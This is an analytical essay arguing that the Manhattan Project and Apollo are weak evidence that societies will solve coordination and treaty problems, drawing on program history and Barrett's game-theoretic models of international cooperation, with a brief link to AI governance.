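# Why engineering triumphs are weak evidence that coordination problems will be solved

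## The argument from the Moon landing

The argument from the Moon landing is that a society that has succeeded at a great technical project is likely to solve its social and political problems too. It usually begins with the words "if we can put a man on the Moon". Most versions are based on the American Apollo program, in which NASA landed astronauts on the Moon in July 1969, or the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War.

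Gaylord Nelson, a Democratic senator from Wisconsin, gave one of the fullest statements of the argument on October 18, 1965, almost four years before the landing. He asked why the specialist who can put a man in space cannot also "figure out a way to keep him out of jail" (Congressional Record, 1965). He also asked why engineers who could send a rocket to Mars could not move people through a city without the horrors of modern traffic, and why the air and water on Earth stayed dirty while scientists could keep instruments free of germs for years in space. He argued that the nation could do all these things if it had "the wit to apply our scientific know-how" to them. He thought it already had the knowledge and the people "to solve almost any problem facing this society", and he introduced a bill to spend up to $125 million on trying.

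The saying was in use before anyone had reached the Moon. *I we/they can put a man on the moon* (bapopik, 2006), a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, collects newspaper examples starting in March 1966, when Senator Robert Kennedy applied the saying to the labor rights of farm workers. Vice President Hubert Humphrey applied it to the ghettos in 1968, and a New York City Council member used it in 2006 about a cable tram that had stopped running. The economist Richard Nelson wrote a book about the contrast, *The Moon and the Ghetto*. Today, according to Origins' *Fly Me to the Moon*, the phrase usually introduces a question about why America has not done something less complicated than going to the Moon.

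Those words "less complicated" point to how the inference works. Written out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The society has done something extraordinarily difficult.
2. Ending poverty (or crime, or the arms race) is no more difficult than that.
3. A society that can do one difficult thing can do anything else that is no more difficult.
4. Therefore the society can end poverty.

The third premise is the weakest. It is true if difficulty is a single scale, like the height of a bar, where a jumper who clears two meters will also clear one and a half, but false if tasks can be difficult in unrelated ways. For example, a weightlifter's record is no reason to expect that he can settle a family quarrel.

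Logically Fallacious' *Appeal to the Moon*, an entry in an online catalog of bad reasoning, classes the saying as a weak analogy and also faults it for moving from what is possible to what is probable. Nelson made that move when he added that, once Americans understood what they were able to do, he was confident they would choose to do it. But some arguments of this form are good. "If NASA can land people on the Moon, it can put a satellite in orbit around the Moon" is a good argument because the second task calls on the same skills as the first. The strength of such an argument depends on how alike the two tasks are, and in what respect.

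### Ability, will and habit

People use the saying to make different claims, which need different evidence. Some mean that the nation can solve its problems, others that it has the will to (or would have, if it cared), and others that human beings tend to solve problems.

Nelson was literally talking about ability. He wanted to put the space program's engineers and their methods to work on cities. He wanted to use systems analysis, which breaks a complicated problem into linked parts, models them on a computer and searches for the cheapest mix of measures. This method suited some of his examples well, such as record-keeping. California's state and local governments then kept 75 miles of filing cabinets, and Nelson expected 354 miles by 1990. Computers eventually took over that work, partly because nearly everyone involved wanted the same thing, to find the right document quickly.

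Nelson hoped to learn how many "ounces" of counseling or job training prevent how many "pounds" of robbery, so that the state could buy the cheapest combination. Crime does not fit this method so easily, because a computer can find the cheapest combination only after someone has decided what the state wants to achieve. Voters disagree about how to rank fewer burglaries, fewer prisoners and the punishment of the guilty.

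The sociologist Ida Hoos (1968), in *Systems Analysis as a Technique for Solving Social Problems*, quoted Nelson's speech as the familiar case for the method and then attacked it on this ground. She observed that a welfare system looks very different to the administrator, the recipient and the politician, so analysts have no agreed objective to start from. They have no end point either, since nobody ever "solves" health or transportation. And when a policy takes from some people to give to others, she saw "no ground rules for identifying the Peter being robbed". Hoos was a hostile critic who disparaged consultants' motives and offered little data, but her point about objectives depends on neither, and Nelson's speech does not address it.

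Some people use the landing to argue about will instead of skill. They say it shows that the nation gets what it decides to pay for, so the problems it still has are ones it has decided to live with. Martin Luther King Jr. argued this way in his August 1967 speech *Where do we go from here?* The economist John Kenneth Galbraith had estimated that a guaranteed annual income would cost about $20 billion a year. King argued that a country that could spend $35 billion a year on the war in Vietnam, and $20 billion on reaching the Moon, could find the money. This is a strong argument about money, because its premise and conclusion are both about the federal budget. But most of its support comes from the comparison with Vietnam. The $20 billion for the Moon covered a whole program spread over years, while an income guarantee would cost that much every year.

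In July 1969, Sylvia Drew, a lawyer for the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, told the *New York Times* that if America failed to end discrimination and hunger, it was not committed to ending them. Her reason was that the Moon landing had shown that "we do what we want to do as a nation". Smithsonian Magazine's *While NASA Was Landing on the Moon* reprints her remarks.

The argument's weak point is the word "we", which treats the nation as a single actor. The same article cites Roger Launius, formerly NASA's chief historian, who found that through most of the 1960s a majority of Americans did not think Apollo was worth its cost. The program still went ahead, because a president and Congress could fund it and engineers could build it without the rest of the country having to change its behavior. Ending discrimination in hiring would have required many employers, some of them unwilling,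 to change their practices. Describing this as a lack of national will hides the fact that some people wanted the change and others did not.

Drew, now Sylvia Drew Ivie, still held in 2019 that the country had lacked the desire, not the money. She pointed out that Watts, a poor district of Los Angeles, had one grocery store at the time of its 1965 uprising and still had one in 2019. Indifference would explain that, but the same thing would happen if plenty of people wanted a second store and no company expected to profit from opening one.

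Some arguments appeal even more broadly to humanity's habit of solving hard problems. In June 1963 President John F. Kennedy (1963), in *Address by President Kennedy at The American University*, told Americans who thought peace with the Soviet Union impossible that human reason and spirit had "often solved the seemingly unsolvable" and could do so again. His evidence is the whole record of human achievement rather than a single feat, which makes the claim very hard to test, because any success can count in its favor and nobody keeps a list of failures beside it. Kennedy also reasoned that man-made problems "can be solved by man", but this does not follow, since people start feuds that they cannot end.

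Kennedy also made a more rigorous argument in the speech. He announced new talks with Moscow on a nuclear test ban and said a deal might hold because even the most hostile nations will keep those treaty obligations that are in their own interest, and only those. That claim is about what each side stands to gain, and its truth doesn't depend on whether anyone has gone into space.

Thomas Paine, the head of NASA, distinguished between these meanings when he met the civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy on July 15, 1969, the day before Apollo 11 left for the Moon. Abernathy had brought poor families and mule-drawn carts to the launch site to protest the spending. Bartels's *Hundreds Demonstrated Against Poverty at Apollo 11 Moon Launch* quotes the memo Paine dictated afterwards, in which he recalled telling Abernathy that NASA's advances were "child's play compared to the tremendously difficult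 human problems" that the protesters faced. Paine had good reason to sound modest in front of protesters the day before a launch, but he also had the most to gain from claiming that NASA's ability would carry over to those problems, and he did not claim it. He did ask Abernathy to see the program as an "encouraging demonstration" of what Americans could do with vision, leadership, competent people and money, which is an appeal to will and habit.

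### Programs, coordination and conflict

A small example shows how the two kinds of task differ. Ten households live on a private road full of potholes, and no rule requires any of them to pay for repairs.

Suppose the households have already pooled their money and hired a contractor to repair the road. The repair is then a small mission-style program, meaning a funded effort under one authority to reach a defined technical goal whose achievement can be checked. The contractor gives the orders, and anyone can drive down the road afterwards to see whether the holes are gone. Apollo was an enormous program of this type.

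Getting the money into the account is a coordination problem, meaning that the parties would all do better by acting together but none can be made to. Suppose the full repair costs $10,000 and is worth $3,000 to each household. If all ten households pay $1,000, each comes out $2,000 ahead. But each $1,000 repairs only a tenth of the road, which is worth $300 to the household that paid. Whatever its neighbors do, that household is $700 better off keeping its money. If all ten households reason this way, none of them pays and the road isn't repaired.

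A household that pays nothing and drives on the road its neighbors repaired is free riding, which means benefiting from what others contribute without contributing. With these numbers, a household comes out ahead by not paying, so free riders need not be lazy or dishonest.

The households also have to divide the bill. This is a distributive problem, meaning that each possible solution leaves different people better and worse off. The family at the near end uses fifty yards of the road and wants everyone to pay by distance. The family at the far end prefers equal shares. A better survey of the road would not settle the dispute, because the two families already agree on the facts about the road.

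Robert Kennedy's 1966 exchange about farm workers concerned a distributive problem of this sort, since collective bargaining decides, among other things, how a farm's income is divided between wages and the grower. According to bapopik, a witness objected that no one could devise a system for farm workers. Kennedy replied that a country about to put a man on the Moon should be able to work out "such a simple problem" after thirty years of talk. Those thirty years of talk suggest that growers understood collective bargaining well enough and expected to lose by it, although both men spoke as though the obstacle were the lack of a design.

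Game theorists use a similar term more narrowly. In a "coordination game", everyone wants to match plans, and the only difficulty is settling on the same one. The standard example is choosing which side of the road to drive on. Once everybody else keeps right, nobody gains by keeping left, so the rule needs almost no enforcement. The unpaid road bill is not a coordination game in this sense, because each household does better by not paying. Here "coordination problem" covers both cases. People who hope that humanity will solve its coordination problems usually use the term this broadly, and they are seldom thinking of cases as easy as choosing a side of the road.

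### What makes evidence weak

An observation supports a conclusion when it is more likely if the conclusion is true than if it is false. The evidence is weak when the observation is nearly as likely either way. Suppose that 95 out of 100 good job applicants come to the interview in a clean shirt, and so do 90 out of 100 bad ones. The likelihood ratio is 95 divided by 90, or about 1.06. Because the ratio is so close to one, a clean shirt should hardly change an employer's opinion of an applicant.

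If societies that are good at settling conflicts of interest and societies that are bad at it could have reached the Moon about equally well, given the money and the engineers, then the landing is weak evidence of which kind of society achieved it. The United States in 1969 is at least one case of a society that was better at engineering than at settling such conflicts. That year, 31.1 percent of African Americans lived in poverty, against 9.5 percent of whites, according to census figures in Smithsonian Magazine. One country in one year cannot establish how often the two abilities differ in this way.

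Weak evidence for a conclusion is not evidence against it, so the Moon landing does not make an end to poverty or a lasting arms treaty any less likely. Someone who gives up the argument from the Moon landing should go back to what they would have expected without it and look for more direct evidence.

The question matters for artificial intelligence because making AI systems safe requires both engineering and agreement among competing companies and governments. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the risks of AI, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, professes a deep belief "in our ability to prevail". Elsewhere, he describes the policy apparatus that must respond as "slow and rickety". How much engineering triumphs support his belief depends on how much evidence they provide about that apparatus.

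## How the Manhattan Project and Apollo worked

The Manhattan Project and Apollo each used a large sum of federal money to produce one specific result within a few years. How their managers did this shows what kinds of difficulty they overcame, and therefore what their success is evidence of.

The table compares the size of the two programs. The dates, costs and shares come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). The number of bomb workers comes from a once-secret personnel report that Wellerstein (2013) describes in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* Apollo's workforce is a round figure for everyone at NASA and its contractors in the mid-1960s, including some who worked on other space projects.

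| | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal years | 1942–1946 | 1960–1973 |
| Cost at the time | $2.2 billion | $19.4 billion |
| Cost in 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion |
| Share of federal spending, peak year | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Share of GDP, peak year | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Largest workforce at one time | about 125,000 | about 400,000 |

Peak employment on the bomb was far below the total number of people who worked on it, because workers at the big sites kept leaving. Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people, roughly one American in 250, had worked on the project by August 1945.

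### The bomb

An atomic bomb needs a material whose atoms split when neutrons hit them and release more neutrons, so that the splitting spreads. In 1942 physicists had two candidates. One was uranium-235, a slightly lighter form of uranium that makes up 0.7 percent of the natural metal. The other was plutonium, an element that forms inside a nuclear reactor. Nobody had yet made more than tiny samples of either or built a working reactor.

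*The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 2010), the US Department of Energy's official history, describes a project in trouble in the summer of 1942. The Army officer in charge moved cautiously and put off buying a site in Tennessee that the scientists wanted at once. Nobody had the authority to settle disagreements between the scientists and the Army, and the project's priority was too low to get scarce materials. In September the Army put Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, in command of the whole project. Within two days he had acted to obtain the site and secured a higher priority rating for materials. The physics and most of the people had not changed since August, so the faster pace is good evidence that a single commander mattered. Later, when the Army could not get enough copper for one plant's magnets, it borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the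 Treasury to use instead.

Groves still had to decide how to make the explosive material, and nobody could tell him which method would work. Uranium-235 is chemically identical to ordinary uranium, so engineers could separate the two only by their small difference in weight. One method pushed uranium gas through a barrier full of microscopic holes, which the lighter molecules pass through slightly more easily. Another fired charged uranium through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter atoms more. A third spun the gas in centrifuges. Engineers could also avoid this separation by making plutonium in reactors.

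In May 1942 the scientists' committee could not choose among these four methods, so it recommended pursuing all of them. By November the centrifuges had failed too often in trials, so Groves and his colleagues dropped them. They planned to take the other three methods straight to full-scale factories, without the small pilot plants that normally come first. Groves believed that time mattered more than money, and that the project should pursue more than one design if none stood out.

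Groves's haste caused problems. At Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site, the magnet coils shorted out, and in December 1943 he had to shut down the first unit. The gas plant was under construction before anyone had made a good enough barrier for it. In 1944 he added a fourth process, which the Navy had been developing separately, and gave a contractor ninety days to bring the plant into operation. By early 1945 the engineers were feeding the output of one process into the next. None of the methods had worked as well as hoped on its own, but together they produced enough uranium for a bomb.

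The plutonium bomb had a worse problem. Its designers had planned to fire one piece of plutonium into another from a gun, making a mass large enough to explode. In 1944 tests showed that plutonium from a reactor contained a second form, plutonium-240, which gives off stray neutrons. These would start the reaction too early, and the two pieces would melt before they met. On July 17 the project's leaders dropped the plutonium gun, although they had already tested two.

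The remaining option was implosion, in which explosives around a ball of plutonium squeeze it inward from all sides at once. It had been a low priority and seemed unlikely to work. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, reorganized the lab around it that same month. In the Trinity test on July 16, 1945, just under a year after the gun's cancellation, his staff set off an implosion device in the New Mexico desert. It exploded with the force of 18,600 tons of TNT.

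### The Moon landing

After the Soviet Union put the first human into space in April 1961, Kennedy asked his advisers which contest in space the United States could still win. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun answered that the country had an excellent chance of winning a race to land on the Moon, because a landing would take a rocket about ten times as powerful as any the Soviets had. On May 25 Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the end of the decade. He chose this goal partly because his experts believed that American engineers could reach it. For that reason alone, Apollo's success is a poor guide to whether problems like poverty or the arms race will be solved, since nobody chose those problems for being solvable.

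NASA then had to decide how to get there. One plan was to fly a single large craft straight to the Moon's surface and back, which would take an enormous new rocket. Another was to assemble the craft in orbit around the Earth. *Enchanted Rendezvous* (Hansen, 1995) tells the story of a third plan, lunar-orbit rendezvous, and its champion, the NASA engineer John Houbolt. In this plan, a mother ship stays in orbit around the Moon while a small lander takes two astronauts down and brings them back up to it. The fuel and heat shield for the journey home never have to land, which saves so much weight that one rocket can launch everything. But the lander had to find and join the mother ship about 240,000 miles from Earth, at a time when no two spacecraft had ever met in orbit.

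According to *Chariots for Apollo*, a history of the spacecraft, NASA's management council unanimously chose lunar-orbit rendezvous on June 22, 1962, after comparing the plans. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, continued to object, but NASA administrator James Webb stood by the choice and Kennedy did not overrule him. The argument had lasted little more than a year. Both sides wanted the same landing and disagreed about weights, costs and dates, and one official had the power to end the dispute.

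NASA then had to make the parts fit together. *The Program Management Concept*, a chapter of a NASA monograph, describes centers, universities and contractors that each had their own view of how to do the work. To impose a common method, NASA brought in military managers, led by Samuel Phillips, an Air Force general who had run the Minuteman missile program. Under his system, a contractor needed approval to change a part if the change affected other parts. A control board weighed the effect on the whole craft before approving it. NASA also kept enough skilled engineers of its own to judge what its contractors delivered, a policy that von Braun called "dirty hands", according to *Managing Saturn*, a history of the rocket program.

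Late in 1963 George Mueller, NASA's new head of human spaceflight, ordered an "all-up" test of the Saturn V, the Moon rocket. Its first flight would use every live stage and carry a spacecraft. Engineers usually flew a new rocket's first stage with dummy stages on top, then added live stages one flight at a time. Von Braun's team was alarmed, but the first launch, in November 1967, succeeded. The second rocket, launched in April 1968, shook violently, lost two engines and could not restart its third stage. Engineers traced the faults using flight recordings and ground tests, and the third Saturn V took a crew around the Moon that December.

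By then NASA had also recovered from a disaster. On January 27, 1967, a fire in the Apollo 1 cabin killed the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee during a rehearsal on the launch pad. The cabin held pure oxygen under pressure, in which ordinary materials burn fiercely, and the hatch opened inward, so the crew could not open it against the pressure. Investigators took the capsule apart and found poor wiring and far too much flammable material, though they never identified the exact spark. Engineers replaced much of that material, built a hatch that opened outward in seconds, added nitrogen to the cabin air on the pad, and tested the changes by setting fires in a full-size model. Astronauts flew in the new capsule in October 1968, twenty-one months after the fire. Three more crews tested parts of the journey before Apollo 11 landed the following July.

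### What the two programs had in common

Six conditions held for both programs:

1. One authority paid for the work and could make decisions about it. The government was also the only customer, so nobody had to persuade the public to buy a bomb or a Moon rocket.
2. Everyone could see whether the program had reached its goal. As Martin and Halina, in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, put it, everyone on the project knew after Trinity that they had succeeded.
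3. Scientists already understood most of the basic principles. Levin and Maas, in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, argue that the United States could have spent 40 percent of its GDP on nuclear weapons in 1932 and still probably not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody could yet break the problem into parts for engineers to work on.
4. Tests quickly showed what was wrong. When the first large reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, lost power within hours of starting in September 1944, physicists soon found that it was producing xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons. The builders had put in spare tubes, which let them add enough fuel to overcome the xenon, and the first batch of irradiated uranium came out on Christmas Day.
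5. The obstacles did not react to the engineers' plans. When a chemist improves a barrier, the uranium atoms do not change so as to get around it. When a tax inspector closes a loophole, accountants look for another one.
6. The programs could succeed without the consent of rivals or of the people who lost by them. About 3,000 residents of the Oak Ridge area had to leave their homes within weeks. Physicists in Chicago urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on Japan, and their superiors overruled them.

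Nothing Germany did affected whether the bomb would work. According to *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on mistaken arms races, Hitler's government had decided against a bomb program in June 1942, before Groves took command. Fear of a German bomb kept American scientists working, but the physics would have been the same if the Germans had been close behind.

A list drawn from two successes could include features that do not matter, since failed programs may share them. Unsuccessful programs provide a rough check. The Federation of American Scientists points to Europe's Human Brain Project, which had €1 billion over ten years and the clear goal of simulating a whole human brain on a computer. It advanced neuroscience but did not produce the simulation, and scientists had warned from the start that the necessary technology did not exist. The Human Brain Project and the War on Cancer, which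 President Nixon began in 1971, both fit the third condition.

Federal energy research offers evidence on the first two conditions. The Congressional Research Service estimated that the government spent $118 billion on it between 1974 and 2008, in 2008 dollars. That was more than either the bomb or Apollo cost, but observers have generally thought the results less successful. The program's managers pursued several goals that sometimes conflicted, such as cheap energy and clean energy, and the technologies they developed had to appeal to private buyers. Some of the difference in results could be due to lower annual funding, though, because the energy programs never received more than 0.1 percent of GDP in a year, a quarter of the peak share of the other two.

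### Coordination by command

One objection is that both programs were themselves feats of coordination. Hundreds of thousands of people worked on each, and for Apollo about 20,000 firms and universities had to deliver parts that fitted together. A NASA monograph calls Apollo "a triumph of management" and quotes von Braun as saying, "We can lick gravity, but sometimes the paperwork is overwhelming." If people can coordinate on that scale, perhaps they can coordinate on other things too.

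The praise is deserved, but most of this coordination was the easy kind, like choosing which side of the road to drive on. Grumman built the lunar lander, and North American Aviation built the command module it had to dock with. Neither company could gain anything from a docking hatch that did not fit. Their engineers needed to know what the other side was building, and Phillips's system gave them that information. Keeping track of such information for millions of parts is very hard, but it does not require anyone to give up something they want.

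Wages resolved most conflicts of interest. A welder at Oak Ridge who stopped turning up stopped getting paid, whereas a household on the private road could free ride on its neighbors. The welder did not have to care about the bomb or trust that the other welders would do their share. Most workers did not know what they were making. The Nuclear Museum's *Spotlight* on why people joined the project describes how Bill Wilcox asked at his job interview what he would be working on and learned only that it was secret.

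The wages came from taxes and wartime borrowing. Compulsory taxation is one way to stop free riding, and the United States had set it up long before 1942. The bomb and the Moon landing therefore show how much a country can do once it has an authority that can collect and spend money. They provide little evidence about how independent parties could set up such an authority, which is the problem the households on the road still have.

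Managers on both projects could settle by order many of the problems that pay did not solve, an authority no one has over foreign governments. In October 1942 the Chicago laboratory could not agree on a reactor design, and Groves gave the scientists a week to choose one. *Chariots for Apollo* reports that the manager in Houston warned General Electric to do nothing without "A WORK ORDER APPROVED BY THE APOLLO SPACECRAFT PROJECT OFFICE".

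Managers could also replace people who left. Construction crews at Hanford lost an average of 20 percent of their workers every month, and resignations outnumbered dismissals by three to one, according to Wellerstein's figures. The project hired more workers. If Russia leaves a treaty to limit missiles, however, the remaining parties cannot replace it with another country.

Some of the work did depend on bargaining. DuPont, the chemical company that Groves wanted for the plutonium plants, still resented accusations that it had profiteered in the First World War. It took the job for its costs plus one dollar and promised to leave the bomb business afterwards. The physicists Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi objected to working under military rule, so Groves agreed to keep Los Alamos civilian for its first year, and it never became a military laboratory. *Suddenly, Tomorrow Came*, a history of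 NASA's Houston center, says that contractors became "cooperators" with the government in designing spacecraft. These cases show that good managers can win people over, but in each one the government held the money and dealt with the other parties separately, during a war or a contest with the Soviet Union that most of them wanted their country to win.

### Apollo's own politics

Congress treated the two programs quite differently. In February 1944 its leaders gave the bomb project something close to a blank check while knowing almost nothing about it, and the Secretary of War discouraged members who asked questions. Gosling writes that secrecy let Groves decide "with little regard for normal peacetime political considerations". Apollo was public, and NASA had to ask Congress for money every year.

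The American public was lukewarm about Apollo. In 1964 Gallup found that only 26 percent of Americans wanted to "go all out" to beat the Russians to the Moon. *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight* (Launius, 2003) found that a majority thought Apollo was worth its cost only at the time of the landing, when 53 percent did. In an April 1970 Harris poll reported by The New Atlantis, 39 percent thought the landing had been worth the money and 56 percent did not. Pollsters changed their questions from year to year, so small movements mean little, but the surveys do not show a nation united behind the project. Launius concludes that Kennedy's government went ahead for Cold War reasons, using spaceflight as a substitute for military confrontation.

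NASA made up for the lack of enthusiasm by building support in Congress, through what a NASA history calls a "coalition building process." The agency put its center for human spaceflight in Houston, whose congressman, Albert Thomas, chaired the House subcommittee that handled NASA's budget. It launched from Florida, designed rockets in Alabama, tested engines in Mississippi and assembled the largest rocket stage in Louisiana. Contractors in California, New York and other states did much of the remaining work. Members of Congress who cared little about the Moon could still vote for jobs at home. Apollo would not have survived without this political success. The strategy worked because NASA could direct jobs and contracts to particular places, while taxpayers across the country shared the cost.

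Support for Apollo lasted only about as long as its goal did. Spending peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing. NASA cancelled the last three planned missions in 1970, and the final crew left the Moon in December 1972. By then this hardly mattered to Kennedy's goal, which the first landing had met for good. Limits on weapons or pollution need lasting support because the parties have to keep complying every year.

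Kennedy tried to turn the race into a joint project. He had raised the idea privately with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in 1961, and on September 20, 1963, he proposed at the United Nations that the two countries explore going to the Moon together. The Soviet government did not accept. Many members of Congress disliked the idea, and Congress put a clause in NASA's budget that forbade spending on a joint landing without its consent. On November 12 Kennedy told Webb to work out proposals anyway. Ten days later an assassin killed Kennedy, and the idea lapsed.

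A joint flight would have raised technical problems, but NASA was solving problems of that sort every month. Kennedy had no way to make Moscow or a reluctant Congress agree. His offer also threatened many members' reason for funding Apollo, which was to beat the Soviets. The two countries did fly together in July 1975, when an Apollo craft docked with a Soviet Soyuz in Earth orbit. The race was over by then, and relations had improved enough by 1972 for the two governments to sign an agreement on the flight.

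## Why agreement between states is a different kind of problem

Kennedy could not order Moscow to join a Moon flight, and no world government exists to tax states or make them sign a treaty. An agreement between states therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party finds it worthwhile to join and comply.

States find it hardest to agree on providing a global public good, a benefit such as a stable climate that every country enjoys whether or not it helped produce it. Each country is tempted to free ride, and the strength of that temptation depends partly on how countries produce the benefit.

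### Four ways to produce a shared benefit

In *Why cooperate?* (2007), Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, sorts global public goods by whose effort determines how much of them the world gets. For some, such as deflecting an asteroid, a single best effort is enough. In a commentary for Resources, written after the 2007 climate talks in Bali, he imagined a massive asteroid due to hit the Earth in 25 years. One successful deflection would save everyone, and a country able to do it would gain so much that it would willingly pay the whole cost. He concluded that the only real limit would be whether engineers could do it.

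Engineers have since moved a small asteroid. On September 26, 2022, NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a rock about 151 meters wide that orbits a larger asteroid. The mission cost $330 million, according to CBS News' *NASA confirms DART probe's crash into an asteroid successfully changed its course*. *NASA's DART impact changed asteroid's orbit forever in planetary defense test* reports that NASA's minimum goal was to shorten the rock's orbit by 73 seconds. NASA's scientists hoped for about ten minutes, and the impact took about 32 minutes off an orbit of 11 hours and 55 minutes. When the European spacecraft Hera reached Dimorphos four years later, it found a crater as wide as the asteroid itself and the asteroid tumbling wildly (Greenwood 2026, *First Images Reveal Results of NASA's Asteroid-Smashing Mission*). The asteroid in Barrett's example would be far heavier, so NASA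 has not yet shown that it could stop that one.

DART was a mission-style program like Apollo. One agency ran it, astronomers could measure the result, and no other country had to change its behavior for it to work.

Governments can still disagree about a single best effort. In *Why Cooperate?*, a review of Barrett's book, Anomaly (2009) points out that leaders would rather have another capable country pay, so the world may get too little of such goods. Geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, raises the opposite worry, since one country might be able to do it alone and its neighbors might badly want to stop it. AI Impacts (2016), a research group that reprinted Barrett's classification, also lists geoengineering as a single best effort.

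Other goods depend on the weakest link, the country that contributes least. A disease can come back from the last place where it survives, so every country has to eliminate it. Barrett's 2007 example was polio, which persisted in trouble spots such as the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan. The incentives are fairly good, because each country wants to do its part as long as all the others do theirs. The problem is usually a government that has lost control of some of its territory, and a better vaccine laboratory elsewhere does not restore that control.

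Limiting climate change depends on the total effort of all countries. Anomaly notes that Monaco and Montenegro would make no noticeable difference if they did nothing, whereas a single careless country can spoil the eradication of a disease. Because small contributions matter little to the climate, each country can assume that its own won't be missed. Each also pays the full cost of its emission cuts but receives only a small part of the benefit.

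The fourth type is mutual restraint, in which countries produce a benefit by all refraining from something, such as testing nuclear weapons. In Barrett's classification, it needs no financing but is hard to enforce, because each country may gain from being the only one that does not refrain. It also requires no invention, and although engineers can help with inspection, they cannot make a government willing to refrain.

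A global problem resembles an engineering mission only when one country's effort is enough to solve it. If the United States can deflect an asteroid, it doesn't matter whether France or Brazil can. But if the United States gives up nuclear testing or cuts its emissions, the result still depends on what other governments decide.

### How many countries can hold a treaty together

Barrett (1997), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, a paper he revised in 1998, used a simple model to work out when countries can sustain full cooperation. In the model, N identical countries each choose whether to cooperate, for example by cutting pollution, or to defect by doing nothing. If z countries cooperate, the payoffs are:

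- each defector gets bz
- each cooperator gets −c + dz

Here c is what a country gives up to cooperate. Each cooperating country adds b to every defector's payoff and d to every cooperator's, including its own. Barrett assumes that c > d ≥ b > 0. Because c is greater than d, a country that cooperates alone loses by it. When d is greater than b, cooperators gain more from each cooperating country than defectors do. Barrett also assumes that a country does better by defecting, whatever the others do, and that each additional cooperator raises the countries' total payoff.

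The private road with ten households fits this model, with c at $1,000 and b and d both at $300.

If the countries choose only once, they all defect. But governments deal with one another year after year, so they can threaten to punish a defector later. The harshest threat is to end cooperation forever after a single defection. Game theorists have proved that this threat, if believed, can sustain cooperation among any number of patient players. This is the main theoretical reason to expect that states can cooperate without a world government.

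Barrett objects that nobody would carry out the threat of permanent punishment. If one country defected for a year, the punishment would leave all the countries with nothing, including the ones doing the punishing, so their diplomats would meet and agree to start again. A government that foresees this will not fear the threat. Barrett therefore requires that the punishing countries prefer punishing to forgiving.

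He then considers a milder punishment, in which the offender must cooperate for a year while all the others defect. During that year only one country is cooperating, so each punisher gets b. If the punishers forgave the offender and everyone cooperated, each would get −c + dN. They will go through with the punishment only if b is at least as large as −c + dN, which is the same as:

N ≤ (b + c)/d

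Adding a country to the treaty raises the payoff from forgiving by d, but the payoff from punishing stays at b. With enough members, the punishers would rather forgive, and the threat stops working. Barrett shows in an appendix that having only some of the countries punish does not help. Two countries can always sustain full cooperation in the model, but even three may be too many. On the private road, where ten households live, the limit is 1,300 divided by 300, or about 4.3 households.

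Barrett's result depends on the assumption that countries can always renegotiate. Other economists have built models in which a treaty covering every country is stable, because the remaining members return to acting separately as soon as anyone leaves. Finus (2008) surveys this literature in *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements* and doubts that these models can explain much, since real countries have such trouble cooperating on global environmental problems. That is a good reason to prefer Barrett's approach for predicting what happens, but it does not prove that governments could never commit to a harsher response.

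### What happens when cooperation gets cheaper

Engineers can lower c, the cost of cooperating, by inventing a cheaper way to do the job. To see how this affects the size of a treaty in Barrett's model, suppose there are five countries and b and d both equal 3.

Suppose first that c is 10. If three countries cooperate, each gets −10 + 9 = −1, so they would do better to stop cooperating. If four cooperate, each gets −10 + 12 = 2. Each of the four knows that the treaty will collapse if it leaves, so all four stay. The fifth country gets 12 by staying out and would get only 5 by joining, so it stays out. A treaty of all five would not last, because any member could leave and get 12 while the other four continued.

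If a new technology cuts c to 4, two countries are enough to make cooperation worthwhile, since each gets −4 + 6 = 2. A third country gets 6 by staying out and would get 5 by joining. The treaty therefore has only two members, although each country would get 11 if all five cooperated. The lower cost makes the remaining members more willing to carry on without a country that leaves, so that country loses less by leaving.

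At a cost of 2, each country gets more from its own effort than it spends. All five cooperate without a treaty.

| Cost of cooperating (c) | Countries cooperating | Each cooperator gets | Each free rider gets | Each would get if all five cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 5, by treaty | 2 | none | 2 |
| 10 | 4, by treaty | 2 | 12 | 5 |
| 4 | 2, by treaty | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| 2 | 5, without a treaty | 13 | none | 13 |

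The row with a cost of 4 is Barrett's own. The other rows are calculated from his formulas, and treating a lower c as better technology is an interpretation of the model. On that interpretation, an invention may not widen a treaty until it brings the cost below each country's own benefit, as cheap solar panels have begun to do in some places. A smaller reduction can shrink the treaty. When c falls from 10 to 4, the five countries' combined payoff rises only from 20 to 22, while their payoff under full cooperation rises from 25 to 55.

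The first row shows Barrett's main result. All five countries join when the cost is 13, but each ends up only 2 better off than with no cooperation. In his example with 150 countries, where b and d are 1 and c is 149, every country cooperates and each gains 1. Barrett concluded that a self-enforcing treaty can include every country only when the total gains from cooperating are small.

*Climate coalitions cannot avert the crisis only by moving first*, by Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza, uses a different model and reaches a partly different result. Each country chooses both how much to emit and how much to spend on cleaning up, and the treaty's members move before the outsiders. Cheaper clean-up then makes large treaties possible, even one that includes every country. But countries in that situation would do nearly as much on their own, so the treaty adds little. The two models differ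 on whether cheaper technology shrinks a treaty, so that prediction is uncertain. In both, the technology helps mainly by making it worthwhile for countries to act alone.

### Do states keep their promises?

One possible objection to Barrett is that most states comply with most of their treaties. The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, whom Barrett quotes, argued in the 1990s that states comply because governments accept a norm that states must honor their agreements. They observed that treaties seldom provide for sanctions and that governments seldom use them, and they thought sanctions would probably not work.

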